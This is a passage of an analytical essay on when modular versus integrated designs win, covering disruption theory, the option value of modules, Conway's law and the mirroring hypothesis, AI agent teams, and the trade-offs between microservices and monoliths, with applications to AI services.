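AI developers have so far moved both toward bringing capabilities in-house and toward leaving them to other firms. Hydari and Muzaffar report that Anthropic has a negotiated partnership with Thomson Reuters, whose CoCounsel product serves lawyers, and that the largest developers' standard business terms exclude customers' data from training. In 2025, OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT that took a small fee on each purchase. By May 2026, OpenAI was advising most app developers to send customers to an outside checkout instead. It had earlier closed its plugin program. Wolfram, a software company that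 took part in the program, kept its software but lost that route to ChatGPT's users. These few cases don't show how much specialist work the developers' own agents have taken over.

Both predictions about firm size could come true at different levels of the industry. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that the companies supplying models and computing power may become very large even as the firms that build on them break up. Chatterji and colleagues add that if a few suppliers dominated AI, costs would rise and profits would fall for everyone downstream. An economy could have thousands of small specialist firms that all depend on the same few suppliers.

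## When do integrated products beat modular ones?

An insurer can switch between suppliers of AI models only if its software works with both suppliers' models, but software that works with any model can't exploit one model's particular strengths. Manufacturers face a similar choice between integrated and modular architectures. Designers of an integrated product shape its parts together and can't change them independently, while each part of a modular product only has to fit an agreed interface. Firms can have contractual reasons to integrate, but they may also do so to improve the product's performance.

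### Scarce performance and surplus performance

In Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, as Danco (2019) summarizes it in *Disruption Theory is Real, but Wrong*, established firms often sell integrated products at high margins. New firms then use cheaper, modular, good-enough technology to win over customers who were paying for more performance than they needed.

Christensen developed the part of the theory about architecture with Matt Verlinden and George Westerman in 2002. A standard interface reduces performance somewhat, because it fixes in advance things engineers could otherwise adjust. While a product falls short of what users need, they will pay for a design whose parts are tuned to one another. Once it exceeds their needs, they stop paying for further improvement and care more about price, choice and how soon they can get it. Makers of modular products can then do better, because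 they can combine parts from competing suppliers and replace one part at a time.

Suppose users need a speed of 100. A tuned machine reaches 90 and a machine made from standard parts reaches 70, so users choose the tuned one. A few years later both are 50 percent faster, at 135 and 105. The tuned machine's lead has grown, but most users no longer benefit from it and buy whichever machine is cheaper.

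Modularity also requires knowing how the parts affect each other. The Christensen Institute (2025) calls an interface interdependent if the design of one part depends on the design of the other. When two parts affect each other unpredictably, the same person, team or organization has to develop both.

The computer industry broadly fits this account. *From Manufacturing to Design* (Lenfle and Baldwin, 2007) recounts that IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981 with a highly modular machine and dominated it within months. By 1990 it had lost control of the design to its suppliers Intel and Microsoft. In disk drives, networks of specialized companies displaced most of the integrated firms that had founded the industry.

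Modular products can also become more integrated again. Even when desktop computers were fast enough, laptops were still heavier and had shorter battery life than buyers wanted, so laptop makers had to fit the parts together more closely. From 2020, Apple replaced the Intel processors in its Macs with its own, which it designed together with the rest of the machine. *Systems Architectures and Innovation* (Miraglia, 2014) cites Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman for the claim that products can move from integrated to modular and back.

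A surplus of performance is not the only reason to make a product modular. IBM designed the System/360, which Lenfle and Baldwin call the first truly modular computer system, between 1961 and 1966, when computing power was very scarce. IBM wanted customers to be able to upgrade without the high cost of rewriting their programs.

### Modules as options

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argued that splitting a product into modules also creates more options, in the financial sense of a right to do something without an obligation to do it. Designers have an option when they develop a new design, because they can keep the old one if the new one turns out worse.

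In *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, Baldwin (2017) compares two computers with four components each. Engineers redesign every component, and each new design is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. The maker of the integrated computer has to accept all four new designs or none, while the maker of the modular computer can accept or reject each one separately. If two designs succeed and two fail, the integrated maker gains nothing and the modular maker gains $40 by keeping only the successes. On average, the redesign is worth $15 to the integrated maker and $40 to the modular one.

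Takizawa (2003), in *Coordination Costs and the Optimal Partition of a Product Design*, restates the general formula. The value of a new design, compared with the old one, follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If designers adopt it only when it is better, the option is worth σ/√(2π) on average, or about 0.4σ. Now split the design into j equal, independent modules without changing the total variance, σ². Each module has a variance of σ²/j and a standard deviation of σ/√j, so the options together are worth

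V(j) = j × (σ/√j) / √(2π) = √j × σ/√(2π)

If the standard deviation (σ) for the whole design is $100, the option on it is worth about $40. If the design is split into four modules, each has a standard deviation of $50 and an option worth about $20. The four options together are worth about $80, which is twice the value of the single option because the total grows with the square root of the number of modules.

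Baldwin and Clark also ran a thought experiment based on System/360, in which going from one module to 25 made the system 25 times as valuable. Splitting alone would make it five times as valuable, and the rest of the gain comes from trying several versions of each module and keeping the best.

These figures leave out the cost of writing the design rules and testing the parts together. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture from the value of the options. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, note that this cost usually rises with the number of modules. If the cost in the example is $5 per module, the best number of modules is about 16, for a net value of about $80. At $10 per module, no number of modules beats the single design.

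The gain from modularity also depends on the modules succeeding or failing independently. In *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, Rodrigues and Armada (2005) criticize Baldwin and Clark for assuming this independence. In the example with four modules, a correlation of 0.5 between the modules' values reduces the gain from 100 percent to about 26 percent, if the total variance stays the same. With perfect correlation there is no gain, because the new modules all succeed or all fail, so designers never want to mix them with old ones.

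When a new version of a base model shared by several AI services improves translation, accounting and customer service together, an operator gains little from being able to upgrade them separately. But new versions sometimes make one service better and another worse, and then the operator would want to upgrade only the one that improved.

Nobody has found a good way to estimate σ. In a retrospective on *Design Rules*, Baldwin recalls that practitioners kept asking where to get it. Analysts can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but most designs have no such record. The model is therefore more useful for explaining what makes modularity valuable than for deciding how many modules a company should use.

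Takizawa and Christensen also seem to disagree about when modularity is most valuable. In Takizawa's version, less uncertainty favors fewer and larger parts, so modularity should be most valuable while a technology is still unpredictable. Christensen expects it to win later. The two views are compatible if designers need time to learn how the parts interact, because the options that modularity creates may be worth most before designers know where to put the boundaries. The earliest computers were highly integrated, and Baldwin warns that splitting a design too early can cause the whole system to fail.

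According to Baldwin's paper, options help only when parts are optional. In a factory where every step is necessary, the slowest step limits output, so a risky experiment at one step endangers the whole output. A computer with optional programs gains from risky experiments because users ignore the failures. An insurer's claims system in which one AI service reads the form, another checks the policy and a third pays the claim is more like the factory, while a catalog of optional tools for an agent is more like the computer.

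### When the parts no longer fit

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied how established firms fail when a rival connects familiar components in a new way. They distinguished knowledge of the components from knowledge of how the components work together. In a large organization, the second kind settles into habits, such as which teams talk to each other and which tests they run. These habits save time while the product's architecture is stable, but they can keep the firm from noticing a change in it.

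Their evidence came from makers of aligners, machines used to print circuits onto chips. Lenfle and Baldwin retell the case of Kasper, a market leader whose engineers examined a new aligner from Canon and concluded it was a copy of their own. They had judged it by criteria developed for Kasper's machines, so they missed the improvement in how the components worked together. Kasper eventually disappeared from the market, and Canon later lost out to Nikon in much the same way.

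Lenfle and Baldwin doubt that this happens everywhere. Architects have worked with windows, doors and floors for centuries and still find new ways to combine them. But a company with a separate team for each AI service could plausibly repeat Kasper's mistake if every team tested only its own service. *The Other Disruption* (2017) argues that changes in architecture threaten a company's survival more than the changes in demand that Christensen described, and recommends an integrated organization as one defense.

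In 2001, Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki described a related danger, the modularity trap. Disk-drive makers had learned to buy standard components from suppliers, but in the 1990s a new kind of magnetic head required engineers to design the head, the disk and the electronics together again. IBM could do this because it made its own components. Firms that had relied on suppliers had lost much of the necessary knowledge. Chesbrough (2005), in *Towards a Dynamics of Modularity*, adds that such firms struggle to adapt and that their past choices can make the trap worse. Bouamama and Shibata (2017), in *Quantifying the emergence of modularity trap Case of Hard Disc Drive industry*, propose measuring how strongly a product's components depend on each other, which might give firms warning.

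*Limits to Modularity* (Ernst, 2004), which draws on interviews with 60 companies and 15 research institutions, describes a similar change in chip design. Shared design rules had let some companies design chips and others manufacture them. As circuits shrank and designers put whole systems on one chip, the rules no longer covered everything that mattered. Checking the design grew to take up 60 to 70 percent of hardware design time.

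Ernst, drawing on Chesbrough, gives four conditions for a market in modules to work. Knowledge of how the parts interact has to spread beyond one firm, buyers and suppliers need an unambiguous language for requirements, they need ways to verify that a part meets them, and there must be enough capable suppliers. AI services seem to have plenty of suppliers, but the language is a bigger problem. Plain English makes almost any two services compatible, but an orchestrator's request for "a careful summary" doesn't define what counts as careful or how to check it.

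Designers can also split a system too finely. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* reports a simulation in which very small modules led to endless cycles of change without improvement. In the bakery, the architect might move the window to make room for the ovens, and the baker might then move the ovens to get more light. Too much integration limited the search and locked in a poor design early, but overly fine modules did more damage in the simulation.

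A company can sometimes profit by making its product less modular. *The Power of Integrality* examines how Shimano, a maker of bicycle parts, did this and turned a competitive industry into a near-monopoly. In the 1980s it introduced gears that clicked into place, which worked reliably only if the shifter, cable, derailleur and sprockets matched. Cyclists had been able to mix brands, and mixed parts had worked well enough, but many preferred the better shifting.

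### How well has Christensen's theory predicted?

A weakness of Christensen's theory is that it requires someone to recognize that a product is good enough before customers stop paying for improvements, but this is usually clear only afterward.

In 2007, Christensen predicted that Apple's iPhone would not succeed, because he saw it as an improved phone in a market with strong incumbents. He later said he had compared it with the wrong product and that it was disrupting the laptop. That may be right, but a theory is hard to test if the comparison can change afterward. The iPhone has also stayed integrated and very profitable for almost two decades, although phones from the many manufacturers that use Google's Android outsell it. Buyers may still value ease of use or appearance long after phones are fast enough.

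Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the broader theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They asked experts about 77 of the examples that Christensen and a coauthor had used, and checked each for four elements of the theory, one of which was that products had come to exceed customers' needs. Only seven examples had all four. This is serious evidence against disruption as a general explanation of why companies fail, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim about architecture, since users might switch to modular products without any established firm failing.

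### Training from end to end

Ngo expects learned connections to beat human-designed interfaces, because he thinks people aren't smart enough to understand the best ways for a mind to represent things. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he noted that end-to-end training, in which one learning process adjusts everything between input and output, was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks.

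Ngo thinks the services model can't simply adopt learned connections everywhere, because each service is supposed to perform a known task. If any useful piece of computing counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination could still be dangerous. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but that it is also hard to combine weaker ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

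Drexler argues in section 17 of *Reframing Superintelligence* that end-to-end training can operate inside a bounded component. For example, a translation service can learn to turn French text into English text in a single end-to-end process and still be bounded. He also argues that general ability covers many tasks with different inputs and outputs, so no single end-to-end training process covers all of it.

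The answer works well for translation. But the argument about general ability looks weaker now that developers can use one training process, text prediction, for many subjects.

Drexler also allows services to exchange embeddings, the lists of numbers neural networks use to represent meaning, and to be trained jointly if they often work together. For example, a language service could supply embeddings to a translator, a spelling corrector and a spam filter, and adjust in response to the errors they report during training. The services would probably all improve, but their shared representation could become unreadable to people. An overseer then couldn't inspect what passes between the services, even though they would remain bounded.

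Voice assistants can be modular or integrated. The older, modular design uses one model to transcribe speech, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. The transcript loses the speaker's tone, and each step adds delay. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-realtime, a single model that takes in and produces speech directly. OpenAI has continued to support the modular design, which gives developers a transcript to check and more control over each step. A bank may accept slower replies in return for a record of the exact text its assistant received.

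In self-driving cars, Tesla replaced much of its handwritten driving code with a network trained end to end in 2024, and began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car. Waymo, which already ran a service without anyone at the wheel, described a design in December 2025 that combines joint training with some interfaces that people can read. Its components exchange learned representations, but the system also produces information about objects and roads, which Waymo uses for safety checks. The two companies also use different sensors and maps, so we can't tell from their records which architecture is better.

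Tools for language models have also become both more integrated and more modular. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3, released in April 2025, in when and how to use tools such as web search. A month earlier, OpenAI had adopted its rival Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, so that developers could connect the same tool to either company's models. Andon Labs uses Claude for its shop and Gemini for its café, which suggests that the models themselves are interchangeable to some extent.

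Integration and modularity can support each other. A model trained with many tools should be better at using an unfamiliar one through a standard interface. The tuning then happens inside the model, while the connection to the tool stays modular, much as Drexler suggests. But a model trained heavily with one company's tools might do worse with other companies' tools, which would give customers a reason to buy the model and its tools together.

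### Is there a point where AI is good enough?

If Christensen is right, the future of modular AI depends partly on whether AI services become good enough for their users. For some tasks they probably will. Once several services can translate a pump manual without errors, the manufacturer has no reason to pay for a better one and can choose by price.

A service that is good enough by itself may not be good enough as part of a larger system. In a job of 50 steps with independent failures, raising each step's success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the whole job's from about 61 to 95 percent. Users could hardly notice this improvement in a single answer but would notice it in a long project, so people need better components as they give AI longer jobs.

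Competition can also remove the limit. A company defending its network needs AI at least as good as its attackers', and a trading firm needs to be faster or better informed than other traders. Their needs rise whenever their rivals improve. Scientific research has no obvious limit either, since solving one problem usually leaves harder ones.

Demand is therefore likely to divide by task. Modular services could take over work with a stable standard of quality, such as routine translation or bookkeeping, while developers keep building tightly integrated systems for research, security and long projects. This would be awkward for Drexler, because the systems with the most dangerous abilities would be the ones whose developers lose most by adding interfaces that people can inspect. Customers or regulators could change that by requiring products to allow inspection, as a bank does when it insists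 on a transcript.

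## Do systems take the shape of the organizations that build them?

A bank that requires a transcript gets a modular voice assistant because of that requirement, but many other interfaces exist only because different people built the parts on either side. The programmer Melvin Conway stated this as a general rule in the 1960s, and Fred Brooks named it Conway's law in his book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Conway recalls that the Harvard Business Review rejected his original paper because he had not proved his thesis, and most of the evidence came decades later from other people.

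### From teams to interfaces

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, pointed out that nobody can assign work on a design without a rough idea of its parts. Assigning the parts to groups then settles who will talk to whom. After that, the organization can't effectively pursue a design that needs close discussion between two groups with no channel between them. In Conway's view, any organized design group is therefore biased toward certain designs.

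Conway then argued that if two parts of the finished system exchange something, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface, while groups whose parts exchange nothing had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the system, with parts as dots and interfaces as lines, therefore matches a diagram of the organization, with groups as dots and communication as lines, except that a group that designed several parts appears only once. In one of Conway's examples, a research company put five people on a COBOL compiler and three on an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

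Conway's argument is looser than it looks. Two groups can talk a great deal without connecting the parts they build, and a programmer can use a published interface without meeting its designer. He conceded in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation.

Conway's explanation of why the effect grows with size is more persuasive. The number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the number of people, so large organizations have to restrict communication for anyone to get work done. If they restrict it to the chain of command, their designs come to resemble the organization chart. Conway therefore thought that research into more efficient communication among designers would be extremely important.

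Management researchers study a broader claim, the mirroring hypothesis. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, define it as the claim that technical dependencies and organizational ties correspond. One part depends on another if changing the second may require changing the first. Ties include communicating, working in the same place and having the same employer. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's depends on neither, the hypothesis predicts a tie between Alice and Bob but none between Carol and either of them.

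The hypothesis does not specify whether the organization shapes the system or the system shapes the organization. Conway thought that an organization's communication shapes its designs. James Thompson, an organization theorist who wrote at about the same time, argued that people whose tasks depend on each other should work in the same group, so that the design shapes the organization. If Conway is right, AI developers who communicate differently will build different systems, but if only Thompson is right, they will arrange themselves around whatever structure the problem already has.

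### How far does a change spread?

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) compares pairs of software products that do the same job but come from very different organizations. One product in each pair came from an open-source community, whose volunteers work in many countries and mostly never meet, and the other from a small team or a single company. If the job alone determined the architecture, the two products should have similar structures.

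They measured structure by propagation cost, the average share of a system's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. Suppose an online shop's software has four files. Checkout calls a function in Prices, Prices calls one in Tax, and Tax calls one in Currency. The table shows how many calls separate the file in each row from the files it depends on, with a zero for the file itself and a dash where there is no dependency.

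| | Checkout | Prices | Tax | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Prices | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tax | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Currency | – | – | – | 0 |

Ten of the 16 cells contain a number, so the propagation cost is 62.5 percent. For a system with thousands of files, a computer can do the same with a matrix M that has a 1 for each direct call and a 0 elsewhere. M² then marks dependencies two calls long, M³ those three calls long, and so on. The propagation cost is the share of cells that are not zero in

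V = M⁰ + M¹ + M² + M³ + …

Propagation cost depends on the pattern of calls as well as their number. If Checkout called the other three files directly, there would still be three calls, but only seven cells would contain a number, and the propagation cost would be about 44 percent. If Currency also called Checkout in the original chain, to look up the customer's country, every file would depend on every other and the propagation cost would be 100 percent.

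In all the pairs, the open-source product had the lower propagation cost.

| Product | Open-source community | Small team or single company |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (later Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

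Gnumeric, the open-source spreadsheet, was the least modular of the open-source products, and the group that built it was the most like a company team. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40 percent of the changes to it, whereas the busiest contributor to the Apache web server had made less than 7 percent. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after they saw the anomaly. They also suggest that Gnumeric's tangled code may have driven contributors away, in which case the code shaped the group.

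The differences are large, but the sample is small and unusual. The researchers considered only successful open-source projects, and because companies rarely share their code, some of the "commercial" products are stand-ins that had an open license. Limited communication is also only one possible explanation. The leaders of a volunteer project may choose a modular design so that strangers can contribute, or volunteers may join the projects whose code they can understand. In either case, AI developers who want outsiders to work on their software might make it modular however well they communicate.

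Organization also seems to affect how well software works. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) studied the 3,404 compiled program files in Windows Vista. It used eight measures of organization, such as how many engineers had edited a file and how many of those had since left Microsoft, to predict which files would be prone to failure in the six months after release. About 86 percent of the files flagged were failure-prone, and the predictions caught 84 percent of all failure-prone files. Predictions based on the complexity of the code were similarly precise, at 79 percent, but caught only 66 percent of the failure-prone files.

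This supports a link between organization and quality, but it does not test Conway's law, because nobody compared Vista's structure with that of its teams. A file may also attract many engineers and fail often because it is difficult, in which case assigning fewer engineers would not fix it.

### Where the correspondence breaks

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring, the match between a system's structure and the structure of the organization that builds it. The studies covered software, cars, aircraft and other industries. Of the 50 that looked for mirroring in firms and industries, 70 percent found it, 22 percent found it in part and 8 percent didn't find it. But of 18 studies that looked for it in open collaborative projects, ten found none.

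An open project can apparently produce modular code without giving each module to a separate group. This would explain why these findings seem to contradict the matched pairs, in which open-source software fitted the hypothesis so well. MacCormack and colleagues measured how modular each product was as a whole, while much of the research on open projects examined whether particular groups of people matched particular modules. Often they didn't. Developers on different continents changed the same module on the same day, and the most active ones worked all over the system.

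Shared tools help to explain how. A contributor can read the current code, change it, test the result and submit it, and others can undo the change if it does damage. Each person can see from the code what the others have done, much as ants that never meet can follow the same trail. Biologists call this stigmergy. It works for small changes that don't depend on what someone else is about to do. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025), a study of 50 software systems, proposes that established interfaces in mature open projects also filter out contributions that don't fit, which is part of a manager's job.

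Firms also break the correspondence when they "know more than they make". A company that assembles a complex product may buy a component but still employ engineers who understand it, because someone has to notice when a change in one component affects another. All 20 studies in the review that assessed this kind of partial mirroring found that it worked well, though Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers tend to study successful firms. Strict mirroring did badly in several cases where a new architecture came from outside, as it did for Kasper.

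Firms may also need to talk to each other even when the way they divided the work was supposed to make that unnecessary. Chrysler once gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two companies started again with daily phone calls.

Mirroring seems to suit stable and fairly simple products best. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* examined 100 components at three air-conditioning firms and found that the firms shared less information with suppliers of loosely coupled components, as long as the component's architecture was stable. *Grounding the “mirroring hypothesis”* (Querbes and Frenken, 2018) found in a theoretical model that perfect mirroring performs well only for products with many components and low complexity.

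### Designing the organization first

If communication shapes the design, a manager who wants a particular architecture can start by rearranging the teams. Software developers call this the inverse Conway maneuver. Kelly reasons in *Empirical research supports Conway's Law* that if the law holds, "architecting software starts with the organization." For example, a company with separate teams for web pages, business rules and the database will probably get software in three layers, and most new features will need work from all three teams. If the company regroups the same people into teams for search, payment and delivery, each team can build most of its features alone.

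A firm can also make its products modular without reorganizing. Colfer and Baldwin describe how outside developers rejected Netscape's browser code as too complex, and a team at the company then redesigned it to be more modular while keeping the same functions. Black and Decker did something similar with its power tools. These cases show that an organization can build a product whose structure differs from its own, but only if its managers make that a priority. Inside a firm, people who sit together and want to help each other tend to add connections between modules, and modules that were designed to be separate often merge into one interconnected system.

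Conway advised organizing a project around its need for communication and keeping the organization flexible, because the first design is almost never the best. People dislike losing their teams and abandoning their work, but an orchestrator can reassign AI agents by giving them new instructions. In *CodeTeam* (2026), several "architect" agents propose designs and a "chief technology officer" agent picks one. The chosen design lists the project's files and divides the work among the developer agents, so each project gets an organization made to fit it.

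### Would AI developers still build modules?

Drexler's case for the services model relies on the fact that software engineers have favored modules for decades. If they did so partly because they couldn't tell each other everything, the precedent is weaker for AI systems that can. A hundred copies of a model that all read the same complete log would resemble a team in one room more than a community of volunteers, and in the matched pairs, changes could spread two to six times as far in the close-knit teams' products as in the volunteers'. Modularity would still have benefits, such as letting developers replace one part at a time, but one of the pressures that produces it would be gone.

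For now, many coding agents work more like the volunteers. An agent may start a new session with no memory of who wrote the code or why, and it can read only a limited amount at once, so it should benefit from being able to change one file without reading many others.

An experiment in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this benefit is large in small programs. In each run, Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to a demonstration program, each in a fresh session. In one version of the program, a new rule normally became another statement in an existing function. In the other, built with Sagenschneider's own framework, OfficeFloor, it became a new function with its own connections. Each version had ten runs under each of five sets of working conditions, for a total of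 6,000 changes.

The total complexity of the finished code varied by only 7 to 20 percent, depending on the measure, but where that complexity ended up varied much more. In the first version it depended heavily on the agent's instructions, while in the OfficeFloor version the instructions had little effect. However, having a second AI agent review each change led the first to consolidate the OfficeFloor code too. The more concentrated code also did better on comprehension, cost and time. This last result is more credible because it goes against Sagenschneider's own framework, though a program with thousands of files might give a different result.

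Other research also suggests that agents don't create modules by default. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports that agents that repeatedly extend a program tend to patch new logic into existing functions instead of creating new ones. According to *Microskill Architecture* (2026), which proposes a remedy, earlier studies found that AI-written code can look modular while its parts depend heavily on one another, and that newer models produce more tightly coupled code.

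Comparisons with human code give a milder picture. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 pairs of functions that people and AI models had written from the same descriptions. The AI functions were about half the size and had about half as much branching. But the descriptions already fixed what each function should do, so the comparison can't show how a model would divide up a whole system. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found only small structural differences between human code and code that AI had probably written, including in how strongly the parts depend on one another. Much of the AI code had to fit into systems that people had designed, which would tend to hide how the models would structure code on their own.

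Testing is a reason to keep software modular, however well its developers communicate. MacCormack and colleagues calculated that a change to one file of Solaris could affect more than 2,400 others on average. Computers can easily rerun thousands of tests, but someone still has to work out which change caused a failure.

Human review also gives companies a commercial reason to ask for modules. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which autonomous agents increased the number of saved changes by 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. People still have to check and combine what the agents write, and they can do this faster with modules because they don't have to reread the whole system for each change. This reason would fade if companies let AI do the reviewing.

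Some separation may be useful because it limits communication. In the agent teams that *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes, agents that verify work see different information than the agents that produce it. An agent that has read another's full reasoning may be more likely to accept a mistake in it. An operator might therefore want barriers between a few roles even if agents could share everything without using any resources. Those barriers would keep the checkers separate, but the parts of the software they check could still depend heavily on each other.

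### Agent teams with company roles

Some developers have modeled their AI systems on companies. ChatDev simulates a software company with agents in the roles of designer, developer and tester (*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, 2026), and MetaGPT gives its agents standard procedures and documents. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that such teams artificially induce Conway's law, because agents with no lasting memory have to pass everything through short messages in ordinary language, as if they were separate departments. It says that people need familiar roles and interfaces where they deal with the system, but that there is no reason for the agents to use the same structure among themselves.

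*How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) measured how giving agents company roles affects the code they write. Two versions of GPT-4o attempted 164 short programming problems under six arrangements. Three of the arrangements produced code that was 50 to 130 percent more complex than code from the other three, and no more likely to be correct. The number of roles didn't determine which arrangements produced the more complex code. Adding an analyst to plan the work for the coder raised complexity. Adding a debugger that ran the code did not, and it lowered complexity when an analyst was also present. So how agents are organized affects what they build. But the experiment used a model that is now old, and it couldn't show whether the boundaries between agents become boundaries between modules, because each problem called for a single function.

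*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would map which people talk to each other, which agents delegate work to which, and which agents share context, then see how well each map predicts which parts of the software change together. The proposal has no results yet. If shared context predicted these changes better than delegation did, developers who want modular software would need to limit what each agent can read as well as give agents separate jobs.

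## Why does software swing between monoliths and microservices?

Programmers were limiting how much one part of a program relies on the details of another long before they had AI agents. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) argued that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change, so that programmers have to rewrite only that module when the decision changes.

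Many companies have since gone further and turned each module into a microservice, a small separate program that the others call over a network. A monolith, by contrast, is software that developers build and deploy as one program. Some companies that split a monolith later rejoined some of the pieces, so the history of software supports the services model less than Drexler's account suggests.

### Hiding a decision

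Parnas's example is a program that makes an index of titles. It lists each title once for every word in it, moving words from the front to the end so that a different word comes first each time, and then sorts the list. *Pride and Prejudice* would also appear as "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and".

Parnas expected most programmers to make one module for each step (reading the titles, rotating the words, sorting and printing) and another to run the others in order. These modules all work directly on shared tables in memory. In his alternative, one module stores the titles and returns parts of them on request, such as the third character of the second word of title 40. No other module depends on how it stores them.

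If the programmers later pack the characters differently in memory, they have to change every module in the first version, but only the storage module in the second. The same is true if there are too many titles to keep in memory at once. Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to divide a program by drawing a flowchart and making each step a module.

Parnas's evidence was limited, because a good programmer could write the indexing program in a week or two and he chose the changes himself. But the argument applies easily to AI services. The insurer's claims system, for example, has a separate service for each step. If all the services read the same claim record directly, a change to the record's layout may affect all of them, and splitting them further would only increase the number affected.

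Hiding enough detail inside a module is also hard. Parnas admitted that his own design specified an order for the rotated titles that the other modules didn't need. This ruled out a version that produced the titles already sorted.

Parnas also pointed out that his two versions might be identical once assembled. The boundaries between modules matter to the people who read and change the code, but the finished program doesn't need them, so a monolith can be thoroughly modular. Because the second version makes many more calls between modules, Parnas wanted a tool that would replace those calls with something faster in the finished program.

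### One order, two designs

*Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* (Gluck, 2020) describes a microservice as a software library that is slower to use because every call crosses a network. Companies accept the delay because each team can release its service on its own schedule, run extra copies of a busy service without copying the quiet ones, and choose its own programming language. Ownership is also clearer, and a crash in one service need not stop the others.

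Suppose a customer orders a kettle. In a monolith with one database, the program reserves a kettle, charges the card and records the order. If the bank refuses the card, the program cancels the reservation, and no other part of the shop's software reads an incomplete order.

With microservices, an order service calls a stock service to reserve the kettle and a payment service to charge the card. If the payment service doesn't reply, the missing reply doesn't show whether it failed before or after charging the card. Sending the request again could charge the customer twice, unless the payment service can detect repeated requests. If the order service cancels the order instead, the kettle still has to be released. An engineer investigating a complaint may have to combine records from all three services. In return, the shop can add payment capacity before a sale, and customers can keep browsing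 while the payment service is down.

The customer then notices that the kettle is going to an old address. Amazon's engineers discussed this case in a 1998 internal plan, which the company's technology chief, Werner Vogels, published in 2022 as *The Distributed Computing Manifesto*. With a central database, a customer service agent changes the address once and every program sees it. If the order travels from service to service, a message about the change has to reach whichever service has the order at that point, and that service has to record whether it made the change in time.

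### How much does splitting cost?

*Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (Ghemawat et al., 2023) lists further drawbacks of microservices. Services have to convert data into a form they can send. An interface becomes hard to change once other teams rely on it, and a feature that touches several services needs several carefully timed releases. Different versions of services may also be incompatible. The paper cites a study in which such incompatibility caused two-thirds of more than 100 catastrophic failures, but the study covered only failures during software upgrades, so the share among all failures is presumably lower.

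Delays add up too. *Application Defined Networks* (Zhu, 2026) reports that one user request can trigger tens or hundreds of calls between services. If a request has to wait for 100 calls, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being slow, about 63 percent of requests will wait for at least one slow call.

Ghemawat and colleagues measured the overhead on a demonstration online shop with eleven services, which they rewrote in a single programming language. Each arrangement handled 10,000 requests a second.

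| Arrangement | Processor cores | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven services with standard tools | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Eleven services with a leaner data format and transport | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| All eleven in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The merged shop used about a ninth of the computing and responded about 14 times as fast. But 50 of the 69 cores saved came from the leaner tools, before the services were merged. Those tools were leaner because the new system handles each request with services from the same release, so messages don't need labels describing their contents. Much of the saving therefore came from giving up independent releases, one of the main reasons to use microservices. A demonstration shop may also do less work per request than a real one, which would make communication a larger share of the computing than usual.

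Ghemawat and colleagues, all at Google, recommend writing a program as one modular whole and letting software determine which parts should run together. Google's *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023) presents an open-source tool for doing this. The tool is close to what Parnas wanted, except that it can also move a module to another machine. The researchers acknowledge that some programs may still have to be split by hand because they are too large for one team or have parts that need different release schedules.

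### Why Amazon and Netflix split their programs

Amazon started with one main program and a set of shared databases. Other programs also read the databases directly, so when engineers changed the layout of the data, they had to change those programs too, even if the programs' jobs had stayed the same. Parnas had described the same problem on a smaller scale. In 1998, Amazon engineers who wanted to handle ten times as many orders proposed that programs should reach the data only through services.

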